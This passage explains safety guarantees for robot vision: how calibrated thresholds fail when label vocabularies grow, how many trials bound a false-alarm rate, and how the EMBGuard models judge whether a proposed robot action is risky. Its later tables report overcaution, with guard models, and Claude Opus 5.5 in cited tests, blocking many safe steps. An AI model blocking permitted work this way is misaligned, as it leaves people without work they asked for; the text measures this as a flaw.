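This guarantee limits misses but not false reports. A detector that always reported a child would satisfy it, and the robot would never light the stove. The team could repeat the procedure on pictures without children to find the lowest threshold at which false reports stay rare. If that threshold is higher than the one for misses, no single threshold meets both limits, and the team needs a better detector or an additional check.

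### Adding names after calibration

*Calibrate Once, Grow the Vocabulary* (November 2026) shows that the guarantee can fail when someone adds names to the prompt. Most of its experiments use segmenters, which label every pixel and, in these experiments, may give a pixel several labels. The researchers chose thresholds to limit the share of pixels missing their true label to 10% with 150 names, then extended the list to 845. With the segmenters CAT-Seg and FC-CLIP, that share rose to between 13.8% and 15.4%, and it exceeded 10% in all 500 random divisions of the images.

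This happens because a label's score depends on the other names in the list. CAT-Seg keeps only the 256 best-scoring names in each part of an image, so new names can push out the right one. In FC-CLIP, the names share a fixed total probability. A third segmenter, SED, instead assigned too many labels, giving each pixel 8.8 when 5.3 would have been enough.

This failure is hard to detect from the output. In one version of CAT-Seg, the average number of labels per pixel rose from 1.91 to 2.16, but meeting the limit would have required 3.47. The failure was worse when a language model chose the extra names for each image, and all three kinds of segmenter then missed over 20% of true labels. The navigation system of Oh and colleagues would face a similar problem if its team calibrated a threshold once and kept it, because its list of hazards changes.

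Adding names to a detector's list after calibration can push its error above the chosen limit. Researchers calibrated three versions of Grounding DINO with the 80 COCO names, then extended the list to 1,204. The error stayed below the 10% limit because the software processed the original and new names in separate chunks. When the researchers instead added 20 names to the same prompt as the original ones, the error rose to 18.3% for Grounding DINO-B but stayed below the limit for the other two versions. OWLv2's error stayed at 9.9% with the full list, as expected for a detector that scores each name independently.

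Scoring every name against a fixed background of other names restores the guarantee for the original names. This can slow segmenters down, and one version of CAT-Seg took 3.7 times as long. Grounding DINO became about six times faster on the list of 1,204 names, but it chose the right name for 15–17% of the objects in the added classes, compared with 24–34% before.

The calibrated threshold does not guarantee the limit on missed pixels for an added name. In one test with CAT-Seg, it missed 23.7% of the pixels that belonged to added names. A separate method lowered this to 9.1% but raised the number of labels per pixel from 6.8 to 28.9. It also assumes that the names with labelled examples are a random sample of the names people may request. The researchers prove that without some such assumption, the only way to guarantee the limit is to accept every label nearly all the time.

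A detector can meet a valid guarantee and still miss objects. The researchers measured whether the label set for each annotated object included the right label. If the detector drew no box around an object, the object counted as covered only at a threshold that accepts every label, which still doesn't locate it. They therefore state that the guarantee does not apply to object recall, the share of objects the detector finds. A robot that must not overlook a child needs a loss that counts a missing box as a miss at every threshold, and with that loss there may be no threshold that meets the limit.

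### How many trials are enough?

Once a team has fixed the model, the prompt and the threshold, it can test the result on new scenes. Suppose the true false-alarm rate is p. The chance of seeing no false alarm in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 100 trials without a false alarm, a team can rule out false-alarm rates above about 3%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, it needs about 3,000 trials without a false alarm, or more if any occur.

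| False alarms seen | Trials needed to show a rate below 1% | Below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 300 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 470 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 630 | about 6,300 |

A detector has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its actual false-alarm rate were 0.05%, half the limit, it would get through 3,000 trials without a false alarm only 22% of the time. At 0.01%, it would do so 74% of the time.

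Small robot trials can't support strong claims. In the university building where Paul and colleagues tested their search of a robot's memory, the best method made one false report in 15 requests for absent objects. The exact upper bound is the value of p that solves

(1 − p)¹⁵ + 15p(1 − p)¹⁴ = 0.05,

which is about 28%. The observed rate of 7% is therefore compatible with a method that makes a false report for more than a quarter of absent objects. The same method missed three of 21 present objects, which is compatible with a miss rate of up to 33%.

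The trials also have to be independent, which repeated frames of one place are not. If 3,000 frames show only 150 places, the test may amount to 150 trials, with a bound of 2%. A team gains more from visiting new rooms than from filming one room for longer. To show a miss rate below 1%, it also needs a separate test with about 300 varied scenes that contain a child or a realistic dummy.

Conformal risk control can guarantee an average error of at most 0.1% after only 999 examples without an error, a third of the number the acceptance test needs. But that guarantee holds only on average over all the sets of examples the team might have collected, including lucky ones that make the detector look better than it is. The acceptance test limits the chance that the team approves a bad detector because of such luck, which is closer to what the team needs to know for a robot near a stove.

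### Judging the action as well as the picture

None of these tests helps if the danger comes from what the robot is about to do. For example, a power strip below a windowsill is harmless until the robot waters the plant above it. *EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) presents two small vision-language models that take a picture and a proposed action, such as "water the plant", and output whether the action is risky, which of seven kinds of risk it involves and what the hazard is.

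EMBGuard's training data consists of about 15,100 pairs of a generated image and an action. In some pairs, the action would trigger a hazard shown in the image. In others, the hazard is present but the action avoids it, for instance by moving the power strip, or the hazard is missing and the same action is safe. A model that learned only to recognise power strips would get many of these wrong.

On 329 pairs with real photographs from homes and laboratories, the larger model, EMBGuard-4B, judged the risk correctly 54.3% of the time, up from 47.3% before training. GPT-5.1 scored 55.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, while people scored 85.6% on a smaller sample. Always answering "risky" would have scored 54.4%, because the action was risky in 179 of the 329 pairs.

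A test on simulated household tasks shows the two kinds of error more clearly. Each task contains one risky step, and the guard judges every step. The figures marked "about" follow from the other published results.

| Guard | Risky steps caught | Safe steps allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 43% |
| EMBGuard-2B | about 76% | 40% |
| EMBGuard-4B | about 71% | 62% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 71% | 66% |
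| GPT-5.1 | 64% | 71% |

EMBGuard-4B performs almost as well as Qwen3-VL-32B, a model eight times its size, and takes about 0.7 seconds per judgement on a single graphics card. But it misses more than a quarter of the risky steps. It also blocks so many safe ones that, if its errors were independent, a plan of five safe steps would get through uninterrupted only about 9% of the time. Newer and larger models can be just as cautious, as Claude Opus 5.5 was in the tests by Cui and colleagues.

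A warning is most useful when it names the right hazard. Choi and colleagues passed the guards' warnings to other models, which then chose the next action. These models chose a suitable precaution 90.4% of the time when the warning gave the correct hazard and kind of risk, but only 28.4% when both were wrong. EMBGuard-4B named the correct hazard in 23.4% of its assessed warnings, so for now it is better suited to stopping a robot than to guiding its next action.

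EMBGuard was not tested on a physical robot. It also checks only what the camera shows, so both the guard and the detector would miss a lit burner outside the picture.
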